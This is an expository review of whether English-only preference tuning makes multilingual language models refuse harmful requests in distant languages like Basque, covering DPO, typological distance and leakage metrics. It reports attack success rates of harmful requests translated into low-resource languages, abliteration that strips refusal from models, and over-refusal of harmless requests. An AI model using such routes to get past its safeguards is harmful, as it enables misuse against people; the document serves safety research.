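# Does English-only preference tuning hold in typologically distant languages?

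## Preference tuning and the multilingual models it is applied to

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and adjust the model to favour the answer that people, or another model acting as judge, prefer. Refusals come partly from this stage. For example, a model that receives an English request for a phishing email in a bank's name will usually decline to write it. Most research of this kind concerns English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, counted 118 English-only safety papers at the main computational-linguistics conferences and workshops of 2024, against 35 that covered any other language. The question here is whether a model that learned to refuse the phishing request in English also refuses it in a language such as Basque, a language isolate (one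 with no demonstrated relatives).

Finished models vary widely in how well their preference tuning holds in distant languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built variants of 200 harmful requests in 60 languages and had another model judge the responses. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. For Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open American model, the ASR was 0.2% in English and 18.2% in Basque. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, it was 0.3% in English and 0.6% in Basque. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a slightly higher ASR in English (8.0%) than in Basque (5.7%).

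These figures show that a large gap is possible but not inevitable. They can't show what effect English training had, because each model went through a long and different training process, which is only partly public for Qwen and Llama. Isolating that effect requires tuning a multilingual model on English pairs alone, then testing it in other languages. If the behaviour also appears in Basque, this is cross-lingual transfer, in which a behaviour trained in one language appears in another. Alignment leakage is the part of the change that appears in English but not in Basque.

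### Pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of unlabeled text. If the text contains many languages, the model learns something of each, but usually far more English than Basque. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and has no particular habit of answering questions or declining them.

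The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers supply requests with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. Preference tuning on pairs of answers follows. The model that a company releases after these stages often has "instruct" in its name, and it behaves very differently from the base model. On one multilingual set of adversarial prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues found that the Llama-3.1-8B base model gave harmful answers 19.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for its instruct version.

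Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, adapted the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to Basque in three stages. They continued its pretraining on about 521 million words of Basque mixed with some English, then trained it on about 518,000 machine-translated instructions and finally on 61,135 machine-translated preference pairs. Meta's own instruct version of the model was weak in Basque, correctly answering 6 of 100 test instructions, compared with 91 of the same 100 in English. Because all three stages used Basque text, the project is an example of tuning in Basque and provides little evidence of how well English preference pairs alone would have worked.

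### Reward models and the DPO loss

The older way to use preference pairs is to train a reward model, which scores answers by how well people would like them. It takes a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. It is trained using the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Once the reward model fits the human comparisons, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is laborious, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a poor reward model can spoil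 all the later steps.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Most of the controlled experiments on English-only tuning use it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the RLHF objective, high reward minus a penalty for drift, and noted that its best solution has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

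The optimal model $\pi$ takes the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and multiplies up the probability of high-reward answers. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": dividing by a total, $Z(x)$, makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi$, plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z$ is hard to compute, but it depends on the request alone. Bradley-Terry compares two answers to one request, so the term cancels, and what remains contains no reward model at all:

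$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Training minimizes this loss, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. In each pair, $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Tuning changes an answer's log-probability by $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before tuning. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because a smaller shift in the probabilities is enough to bring the loss down.

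This example uses a pair from the English dataset that Corral and colleagues translated. The request is to classify the emotion in "I had a lovely day" as happy, sad or neutral. The preferred answer is "happy", with a short explanation, and the rejected answer is "neutral", also with an explanation. The log-probabilities below are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Neuwinger and colleagues used in their DPO run.

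| Answer | Log-probability, frozen copy | Log-probability, model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred ("happy") | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| Rejected ("neutral") | −35 | −43 | −8 |

Before the first step, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$, even though the wrong answer is about 150 times likelier than the right one under the model. After some training, with the changes in the table, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-8)) = 1$. Since $\sigma(1)$ is 0.731, the loss has dropped to 0.313, and the right answer is now about 150 times likelier than the wrong one. The pair also has less effect on the weights, because each pair counts in proportion to how badly the model still ranks its two answers. For this pair, that factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27.

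The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the preferred answer had *fallen* by 2 and the rejected one by 12, the loss would still be 0.313. A pair therefore determines which answer gains on the other, but not where the lost probability goes. If every pair in $\mathcal{D}$ is English, the loss has no term for Basque answers, so it neither pushes them in any direction nor ties them to the frozen copy. Basque answers can still change, because the English pairs adjust the weights $\theta$ that produce them.

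### What "English-only" covers

English-only tuning uses only English pairs in the last stage of training, preference tuning, after the model has been pretrained on many languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tuned several pretrained models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text, and tested them in 17 languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used 2,889 English pairs in their English-only run. Each of these pairs has a harmful request, a preferred answer that refuses it, and a rejected answer that complies.

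English-only preference tuning has practical appeal because preference pairs are scarce in most languages and translation introduces mistakes. In the Basque version of the "lovely day" pair, the system translated "sentence" as *otoitz*, which means "prayer", so the request is for the emotion in the following prayer.

A harder problem is that many experimenters start from an instruct model, which may already have had safety training in several languages. Meta incorporated findings from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) into its safety tuning data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Other developers disclose less. Among 24 top-ranked models with published system reports, Yong and colleagues found that 20 supported many languages, but multilingual safety training and red-teaming were reported for only 5. If a model with an unknown training history refuses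 in Latvian after English-only tuning, the refusal may come from the English preference pairs or from Latvian examples that its developer used earlier.

Krasnodębska and colleagues dealt with this by starting from "abliterated" models. Abliteration finds the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests and removes that component, after which the model largely stops refusing. Before any experimental tuning, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 0.60% in English and 34.55% in Latvian. The abliterated version had rates of 74.71% and 53.89%, high enough in both languages to show what new pairs add. This seems to be the cleaner design, but abliteration disables refusal without undoing the rest of the earlier training, so a few thousand English pairs may be restoring something that the model had already learned in other languages.

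Starting from a base model avoids only part of the difficulty, because a model labelled "base" may already have been trained on refusals. On the same adversarial prompts as before, Neuwinger and colleagues found that the base version of Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, gave harmful answers 12.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the base version of its successor, Apertus-v1.5-8B. The newer model also refused about a third of the harmless requests in their test. These results suggest that its pretraining data included refusals. The most informative experiments therefore report the same measurements before and after tuning, in every language.

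### Toxicity, helpfulness and refusal

"Alignment" in this literature covers at least three behaviours, and the studies differ in which of them they train.

Tests of *avoiding toxic text* usually give the model a hostile or suggestive opening and check whether its continuation is abusive. The opening need not contain a question to answer or a request to refuse, and a bland or even slightly incoherent continuation passes.

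*Giving preferred answers* means being correct, relevant and useful, as in the "lovely day" example. This depends most on how well the model knows the language. Training on an English pair can make an accurate answer more likely than a sloppy one, but it can't teach the model Basque vocabulary or grammar that it didn't learn in pretraining.

*Refusing harmful requests* requires the model to recognise, in whatever language the request comes, that it is harmful, and then to decline. The refusal itself can be a stock phrase. The recognition is the harder part, and a model can also overdo it. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the usual cost. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an ASR of only 2.4% in Basque in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, but it refused 28.6% of harmless Basque requests with similar wording. (The true rate may be lower, since human reviewers endorsed only 65% of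 the "harmless" labels in a sample from 11 languages.)

Since the demands differ, success in one behaviour is weak evidence of success in another. The base version of Qwen3.5 gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the adversarial prompts, yet scored 45.7% on a multilingual toxicity test, about as badly as the Llama-3.1 base model at 48.2%. A model can also do well on refusal and badly on helpfulness. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes an untuned model that "refused" every harmful prompt in Hausa, a major language of West Africa, but was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts, often failing to engage with the Hausa text. Distinguishing such a failure to understand from a real refusal requires measurements beyond the ASR.

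Early work suggested that transfer across languages depends on the task. Li and colleagues reviewed the results available in 2024 and noted that preference tuning on mostly English data had harmed question answering in other languages, whereas English reward models had worked for summarization across languages. Refusal of malicious requests had transferred poorly, even to Chinese, for which training text is abundant. In their own experiments, toxicity fell in all 17 languages they tested. These models are now old, and the newer refusal experiments need to be judged separately. Still, a claim that "alignment transfers" is hard to assess without knowing which behaviour it concerns.

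### Why a change in English might carry over, and why it might fade

One reason to expect English-only preference tuning to work in other languages is that a multilingual model has a single set of weights. If it represents the idea of an insult or a dangerous request in much the same way in every language, then changing how it handles that idea in English also changes how it handles it in the others. Li and colleagues found some direct support for this. Certain neurons in their models became active on toxic prompts in many languages, and English-only DPO suppressed that activity.

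The opposing view is that languages share representations unevenly, so the effect of English tuning should weaken as a language's representations diverge from those of English. The same experiments also offer some support for this view. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and Li and colleagues suggest that these languages were less well aligned with English inside the model because it had seen less pretraining text in them. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), which covers languages including Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, also found uneven sharing. The internal direction associated with refusal worked broadly across languages when it was taken from a well-aligned language, but failed on every target when it was taken from a strongly misaligned one. English is normally among the well-aligned languages, so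 this result is moderately encouraging for English-only tuning, although steering a model along a direction is a different intervention from retraining it.

"Uneven" can mean more than one thing, however, and each meaning leads to different predictions. If difficulty depends on typological distance (how far two languages differ in structural features such as word order and case marking), Korean should be hard despite its ample supply of text, and Luxembourgish, a close relative of German, should be easy. If difficulty depends on the amount of training text, Korean should be the easier of the two. Tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens a model's tokenizer produces per word, could matter separately from both. Basque is structurally remote from English and also short of text, so a failure in Basque wouldn't by itself show whether distance or lack of text was the cause.

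## What makes a language distant, and how well distance predicts transfer

Most languages are far from English in some respects and close in others. Basque, for example, has a very different structure and little available text, but it uses the same alphabet. The six respects that matter here are ancestry, grammar, word structure, script, tokenizer fertility and resource level. Papers often use "distant" or "low-resource" loosely to cover several of them at once.

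### Six kinds of distance

*Ancestry* is descent from a common parent language. English and Latvian are both Indo-European, while Finnish is Uralic and Turkish is Turkic. Basque is an isolate, but Korean's status is less settled. *M3TQA* (2025), a multilingual set of questions about tables, lists Korean as an isolate, while *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, assigns it to its own small family, Koreanic. Many linguists count the speech of Jeju island as a second member of that family. Such labels need checking, since *M3TQA* also lists Greenlandic as an isolate, although it belongs to the Eskimo-Aleut family.

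Most papers use "typological distance" to mean *grammatical distance*, which doesn't follow from ancestry. Hindi is related to English but puts the verb at the end of the sentence, as Basque, Turkish and Korean do. Vietnamese has the same basic subject-verb-object order as English, though the two languages are unrelated.

*Morphological richness* is how much grammatical information a language packs into its word forms. Isolating languages such as Vietnamese pack in almost none, and use separate words to mark plural or past. In fusional languages such as Latvian, one ending can carry several pieces of information. The *-am* in *tēvam* ("to the father") marks the dative case, the singular and the masculine. Agglutinative languages string together endings that mostly have one meaning each. Polysynthetic languages such as Greenlandic can express a whole English sentence in one word.

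The Turkish word *evlerinden* ("from their houses") is a simple case of agglutination. Raja (2026), in *வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)*, splits it into *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-in* (here "their") and *-den* (from). The Basque *etxeetatik* ("from the houses") is built similarly, from *etxe* (house), *-eta-* (plural) and *-tik* (from). Most tokenizers don't follow this structure, because they build their vocabulary from letter sequences that are frequent in a sample of text. In Raja's example, a tokenizer might cut the Turkish word into *evle / rinden*. This splits the plural ending and leaves no piece that means "house", so the model has to learn the connection between *evle* and *ev* from usage.

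This cut is hypothetical, but Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, recorded real ones for Ukrainian, another language with rich word structure. Llama 3.3's tokenizer splits the word for "responsibility", *vidpovidalnist* in Latin letters, into four tokens (*vid / povid / al / nist*), keeping the stem *povid* whole. Qwen3's tokenizer splits the word into nine (*v / i / d / pov / i / d / aln / i / st*), three of which make up the stem.

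*Script* is the writing system. A shared alphabet lets two languages share tokens, especially for names and borrowed words. *Tokenizer fertility* depends on the model as well as the language, since each model family has its own tokenizer.

*Resource level* is the amount of training text available in a language. Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their training data, so researchers usually substitute a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) classifies a language as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium if it is 0.1% to 1%, and low if it is below 0.1%. *M-GATE* reports shares of 0.84% for Korean, 0.37% for Finnish and 0.049% for Basque in a 2026 crawl. These shares are rough. Common Crawl's own figure for Basque was 0.0306% about six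 months earlier (Vaughan, 2025, *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*), and *M-GATE* warns that automatic language identification probably undercounts some languages in non-Latin scripts.

Labels such as "high-resource" and "low-resource" are worse, because sources assign them inconsistently. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which describes a model for comparing sentences across languages, rates Swahili as high-resource and Yoruba as low. The web corpus *FineWeb2* (2025) rates Swahili as low. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a speech collection, puts both languages in class 2 of a widely used scale from 0 to 5. The languages covered by a claim that a behaviour "fails in low-resource languages" can therefore depend on which list is used.

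The table compares eight languages on the six notions. Word order represents grammar as a whole. The text column gives the amount of each language in the training data of *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), a study that used 70 languages. The fertility column gives the lowest and highest values across several tokenizers. These values come from Ovcharov for Finnish and Latvian, *FineWeb2* for Turkish, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) for Swahili and Yoruba. The sources used different texts and tokenizers, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. A dash marks a missing figure.

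| Language | Family | Basic word order | Word structure | Script | Tokens per word | Text (billion bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | isolate | subject–object–verb | agglutinative | Latin | – | 4.6 |
| Korean | Koreanic | subject–object–verb | agglutinative | Hangul | – | 229 |
| Finnish | Uralic | subject–verb–object | agglutinative | Latin | 2.61–3.41 | 154 |
| Turkish | Turkic | subject–object–verb | agglutinative | Latin | 1.72–3.18 | 306 |
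| Latvian | Indo-European | subject–verb–object | fusional | Latin | 2.52–3.42 | 36 |
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | subject–verb–object | agglutinative | Latin | 1.60–2.51 | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | subject–verb–object | isolating | Latin | – | 343 |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | subject–verb–object | mostly isolating | Latin | 1.69–3.14 | – |

Basque and Korean both put the verb last and both agglutinate, but Korean has about 50 times as much text. If a model refuses a harmful request in Korean and complies in Basque, their shared grammar can't be the reason. The comparison is imperfect because the script also differs and developers have more commercial reason to tune a model in Korean. Latvian is the only relative of English in the table, yet it has less than a quarter of the text that Finnish has, and tokenizers split the two about equally finely. Vietnamese is unrelated to English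 and has plenty of text.

### Measured fertility

Ovcharov measured fertility (tokens per word) on the same sentences in 25 European languages, so differences in content can't explain the results. Averaged over six tokenizers, fertility was 1.23 for English, 1.46 for Spanish, 1.76 for German, 2.25 for Polish, 2.71 for Hungarian, 2.97 for Latvian, 2.99 for Finnish and 3.09 for Greek. Rich word structure explains much but not all of this order. Ukrainian averaged 2.66, well above Polish and Czech (2.28), whose grammar is about as complex. Ovcharov attributes the gap partly to the scarcity of Ukrainian in training data. The choice of tokenizer also had a large effect, with Greek ranging from 2.29 with Llama 4 Maverick to 5.73 with Qwen3.

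Yoruba and Swahili show even more clearly that fertility and morphological richness are different things. Yoruba words change little in form, whereas a Swahili word can combine many parts, such as the five in *ninawapenda* ("I love them"), *ni-na-wa-pend-a*. Yet Yoruba had the higher fertility with all 11 tokenizers in *The African Language Tax*. Llama 4's tokenizer, for example, used 2.64 tokens per word for Yoruba and 2.12 for Swahili. A likely cause is spelling, since Yoruba uses tone marks and dotted letters that are rare in other languages' text.

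Fertility is also hard to compare across languages because the units differ. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, counts tokens per space-separated word for alphabetic scripts but per character for Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. Gemma 3's resulting "fertility" of 0.37 for Thai shouldn't be compared with its figure for English. Gubler advises comparing tokenizers within one language. Vietnamese has a milder form of the problem because it puts spaces between syllables. Even among languages that put spaces between words, a word in one isn't equivalent to a word in another. Three tokens for *evlerinden*, for example, is no more than a tokenizer would use for "from their houses".

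High fertility seems to be a modest handicap in languages a model has trained on, but it doesn't indicate worse performance in languages the model hasn't learned. In *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, each standard deviation of fertility went with slightly worse text prediction, by 0.018 bits per byte, in the 31 languages on which the models had trained. When the test covered 215 languages, most of them absent from training, the association reversed, with a correlation of −0.57.

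### How databases turn grammar into a distance

Measuring the grammatical distance between languages requires a database of their structural features. The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) and the newer Grambank record, for example, whether a language has prepositions or where it places the adjective. Grambank has 195 features for 2,467 languages. A third database, URIEL, merges several sources into vectors (lists of numbers). Researchers usually get precomputed distances from URIEL through a program called lang2vec.

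The calculation below uses six features of the kind these databases hold, each marked 1 for yes or 0 for no according to the language's usual pattern.

| Feature | English | Vietnamese | Turkish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object follows verb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has prepositions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case endings on subject or object nouns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plural endings on nouns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
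| Adjective precedes noun | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative clause precedes noun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Hamming distance is the share of features on which two languages differ. English and Basque differ on five of the six features, so their distance is 0.83. The distance from English is 0.67 for Turkish and 0.33 for Vietnamese. Turkish and Basque, which have no known common ancestor, differ on only one feature, the position of the adjective, so their distance is 0.17.

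The other common measure is the cosine distance between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The product $a \cdot b$ counts the features on which both languages have a 1, and $\lVert a \rVert$ is the square root of the number of 1s in $a$. English has four 1s and Basque has three, but they share only one, for plural endings. Their distance is therefore $1 - 1/(2 \times \sqrt{3}) = 0.71$. The distance from English is 0.50 for Turkish and 0.29 for Vietnamese. Hamming distance gives the same ranking here, but the two measures won't always agree, because they treat features that both languages lack differently. English and Vietnamese both lack case endings, which makes them more similar by Hamming distance but doesn't affect the cosine.

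Real databases have many gaps. Suppose the entry for Turkish case endings were missing. Dropping the feature gives a Hamming distance from English of 3/5, or 0.60. Filling the gap with a default of 0 gives 0.50, and copying the value from the most similar language in the table, Basque, restores the correct 0.67. Researchers use all three methods. *A study of conceptual language similarity* (2023) used URIEL vectors with 289 features and filled the gaps from similar languages. For Grambank, it removed unknown values and kept only the 50 most frequent features.

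Defaults are the most dangerous way to fill gaps, because the user may not notice them. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (Toossi, Huai and colleagues, 2024) found that URIEL had no typological information for 31% of its languages but returned distances for them anyway. *URIEL+* (2024), a revised version, offers a choice of methods for filling gaps and confidence scores for each distance. Coverage is often poor for the languages most relevant to this question. For example, *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) notes that the databases are incomplete for many African languages. Copying from similar languages is also riskier for an isolate, which has no relatives to copy from.

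### The record on pretraining, mathematics and translation

The most direct test of these distances concerns pretraining. An earlier project, ATLAS, measured how much training on one language helps a model in another. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) tried to predict ATLAS's scores for all 552 ordered pairs of 24 languages. Their main predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and they gave it 387 individual features from WALS and Grambank. They hid all pairs that involved one language, fitted the forest to the rest, predicted the hidden scores, and repeated this for each language.

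The forest explained 49% of the variance in the hidden scores, with a correlation of 0.705 between predicted and actual values. A regression on six ready-made URIEL distances (genetic, geographic, syntactic and so on) had a correlation of 0.095 and did slightly worse than always guessing the average. The cosine distance from lang2vec explained about 1% of the variance.

The case for typology is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Harmsen and colleagues also built a control forest from five non-typological facts: script, family, subfamily, region and size of Wikipedia. It reached a correlation of 0.62, and with only 24 languages they couldn't statistically distinguish it from the typological forest. When they chose both forests' settings using only the training data, the scores were nearly equal, 0.58 for typology and 0.57 for the control. The typological forest also did much worse,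 with a correlation of about 0.41, on pairs where neither language was in its training data, which is the situation of anyone hoping to predict results for a new language.

Gaps in the databases strongly affected the results of this harder test. The 24 languages each had at least 70% of their Grambank features recorded. When Harmsen and colleagues relaxed this threshold to include Telugu, Thai and Indonesian, the correlation improved to 0.51. Adding Central Kurdish, which had 8% coverage, then reduced it to −0.01.

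*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) tests mathematics on models closer to the ones people use. Native speakers adapted 100 templates for grade-school word problems into 15 languages, keeping the reasoning steps the same in every language, and the researchers generated 20 problems from each template. They tested openly available instruct models of many sizes and fitted a regression for the odds of a correct answer. Its language features were the number of Common Crawl pages, the URIEL cosine distance from English over 103 grammatical features, and fertility.

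The amount of text mattered most among these. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of Common Crawl pages added 0.77 to the log-odds of a correct answer, while an increase of one standard deviation in distance subtracted 0.25. If a model solves a problem half the time, its success rate would rise to about 68% with more text or fall to about 44% with more distance. An overall distance measure can therefore add some information about accuracy, even when the regression includes resource level.

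Grammar's separate role is less certain, because distance and fertility were strongly correlated (0.8). Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore included fertility only as each model's deviation from the language's average, which had no significant effect. The coefficient for distance thus includes any harm from a language's typical fertility. Larger models and models that reason before answering had a smaller gap between languages with much text and those with little, but neither size nor reasoning reliably reduced the effect of distance.

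The regression predicted which languages would be hard much better than it predicted which models would fail in them. Language features accounted for 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. For example, several large models did far worse than predicted in Estonian, a relative of Finnish. This is probably partly because Common Crawl is the same for every model, while training data is not. Olmo 2, whose pretraining data was about 90% English, scored about 42 points higher in English than in the other languages on average. For EuroLLM, whose pretraining data was about 50% English, the gap was 7 points. The two families also differ in other ways, so training data may not explain the whole difference.

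Work on translation points to a particular feature of grammar. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested two models, NLLB-200 and the newer Tower+, on translating from seven source languages into 52 others. They scored quality with chrF++, which measures how much a translation's character sequences overlap with those of a human translation. In their regressions, they controlled for the amount of web text in the target language, its genetic distance from the source and whether the two share a script.

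Head-finality, the tendency to put the main word of a phrase last, still predicted lower quality. Basque, Turkish and Korean, for example, place the verb after its object. An increase of one standard deviation in head-finality predicted a drop of 2.6 points with NLLB-200 and 3.1 with Tower+. Genetic distance had a small effect with NLLB-200 and none with Tower+. A greater variety of word forms, a rough index of morphological richness, predicted a significant drop of 2 points, but only with Tower+. Fertility had no significant effect with either model. These effects were all small compared with that of official support. Tower+ scored about 15 points higher in the languages its developers had specifically trained it for.

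Some of the penalty could come from chrF++, which measures matching letters rather than meaning. Writing good Turkish is also harder than producing a stock refusal in Turkish, so these results are more relevant to helpfulness than to refusal.

Other results on overall distance are mixed. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that distance strongly predicts how well a model's internal mechanisms for grammatical tasks, such as number agreement, carry over between languages. Grammar should matter most in such tasks. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) studied a task that depends more on content, labelling the role of each sentence in a paper, and found that linguistic proximity did not predict transfer after controlling for performance in the source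 language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) found mostly no correlation between URIEL similarity and transfer when models learned from examples in the prompt, but describes the link as well established for fine-tuning (further training of the weights). Preference tuning is a kind of fine-tuning, so the null result for learning from prompts may not apply to it.

### Why single features can predict where a total does not

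In one baseline, Harmsen and colleagues replaced the individual features with a single score for typological similarity, and the correlation with transfer fell to 0.04. Something about combining the features removed most of the information that predicted transfer.

The most likely explanation is that irrelevant features dilute the relevant ones. In the six-feature example, suppose that only case endings made a language harder for a model. Turkish and Basque would then be equally hard, and Vietnamese no harder than English. But the total distance ranks Basque as harder than Turkish, because of its adjectives, and puts Vietnamese at a third of the maximum distance from English. In a vector of 103 features, the one that matters has even less weight. Some traits are also counted more than once. WALS has separate entries for the order of subject, object and verb, the order of object and verb,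 and the relationship between object-verb order and the order of adpositions. *Less is More* (2025) treats this redundancy as a defect and argues for smaller sets of features. A random forest can give irrelevant features little weight, while a fixed distance always includes them.

The distance between two languages is also the same in both directions, whereas transfer from Turkish to English can differ from transfer from English to Turkish. This matters less for English-only tuning, where the source is always English. It matters more that some features may make a language hard to transfer to whatever the source. Hirak and colleagues used seven source languages, including Turkish, which is head-final, and found no significant evidence that the penalty for head-final targets depended on how head-final the source was. If that is right, head-final languages are harder because of the feature itself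 and not because they differ from English, though seven sources are few for testing this.

The success of single features also calls for some suspicion. The forest received the full profile of both languages in each pair, so it could in effect identify a language and learn that transfer to or from it is generally weak. That would explain why it did worse on pairs of unseen languages. The best single feature reached a correlation of 0.62, but only 0.47 when Harmsen and colleagues selected it without using the test languages, and the list of the 25 most important features changed almost completely depending on which language they left out. Languages inherit and borrow features together, so one feature can be a proxy for many others, or for a region or an amount of text. Such a proxy could easily mislead for Basque, which shares much of its grammar with Turkish and Korean but has only a small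 fraction of their text.

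## How to tell transferred alignment from a failure to understand

Testing any of these predictors on preference tuning requires measuring how much of the tuning's effect is missing in each language. It also requires evidence that a low rate of harmful answers in a language such as Basque comes from refusals rather than from the model's failure to understand the requests.

### A formula for leakage

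The relative reduction, $R$, is the share of the unwanted behaviour that tuning removes. Leakage is the relative reduction in English minus the relative reduction in the other language:

$$R = \frac{\text{rate before} - \text{rate after}}{\text{rate before}} \qquad\qquad \text{leakage} = R_{\text{English}} - R_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose English-only tuning lowers a model's ASR from 60% to 6% in English and from 40% to 16% in Basque (invented numbers). $R$ is then 54/60 = 0.90 in English and 24/40 = 0.60 in Basque, so leakage is 0.30. Zero leakage would mean that ASR fell by the same proportion in both languages, and a negative value would mean that it fell by a larger proportion in Basque.

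$R$ is unreliable when the starting rate is low and undefined when it is zero. On 200 prompts, a fall in ASR from 1% to 0.5% gives an $R$ of 0.50, but only one answer has changed. Ordinary instruct models often start this low in English, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did.

Different starting rates can make comparisons misleading even with unlimited prompts. Suppose that tuning lowers the log-odds of a harmful answer by 2 in both languages, so its effect is equally strong. If English starts at 20%, its ASR falls to 3.3%, and $R$ is 0.84. If Basque starts at 60%, its ASR falls to 16.9%, and $R$ is 0.72. The formula gives a leakage of 0.12, although the effect on the log-odds was no weaker in Basque. Subtracting the raw rates instead makes the effect look stronger in Basque, where ASR falls by 43 points, than in English, where it falls by 17. Readers can check for this if a study reports all four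 rates, before and after tuning in each language.

A finished model usually comes with no version from before preference tuning to compare it with, so researchers usually subtract its attack success rate (ASR) in one language from its ASR in another. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) does this for six older models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101, a multilingual model from Cohere, had an ASR of 60% in English and 25% in Yoruba, but native speakers judged that it had understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts, so the lower ASR may not mean that it is safer in Yoruba.

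### Five explanations of one score

A judge might label the answer to the Basque request for a phishing email in a bank's name "safe" or "unsafe" for any of at least five reasons.

| What happened | Effect on ASR | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognised the harm and declined | Low for the right reason | Send harmless requests in similar wording |
| The model didn't understand the request | Low because the answer is useless | Ask the model to restate the request, or have native speakers read the answers |
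| The model answered in another language | Depends on the judge's instructions | Record the language of every answer |
| The translator changed the request | Can go either way | Have native speakers compare the two versions |
| The judge mislabelled the answer | Can go either way | Compare the judge with people in each language |

The check with harmless requests also helps interpret a high ASR. A model might comply with harmful requests in a low-resource language because it follows all kinds of instructions badly there, including its training to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested this by measuring refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. Models often complied with harmful requests in these languages while still answering harmless ones, so the failure was specific to refusal.

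### Incomprehension that looks like safety

The Hausa study mentioned earlier, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, contains an extreme case of incomprehension. The untuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "refused" all 500 harmful prompts, but the judge, Google's Gemini, rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality. Asked how to steal candles from a particular shop, Qwen gave a muddled description of the shop without declining the request. Asked what *dahu* is (a food made from millet), it replied in Chinese.

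The score was perfect because Gemini was instructed to label each answer either safe or unsafe, and nonsense contains no harmful advice. The "low quality" category includes coherent answers written entirely in the wrong language as well as gibberish, so some of the 96.2% may have been real refusals in English or Chinese, although the published examples are not.

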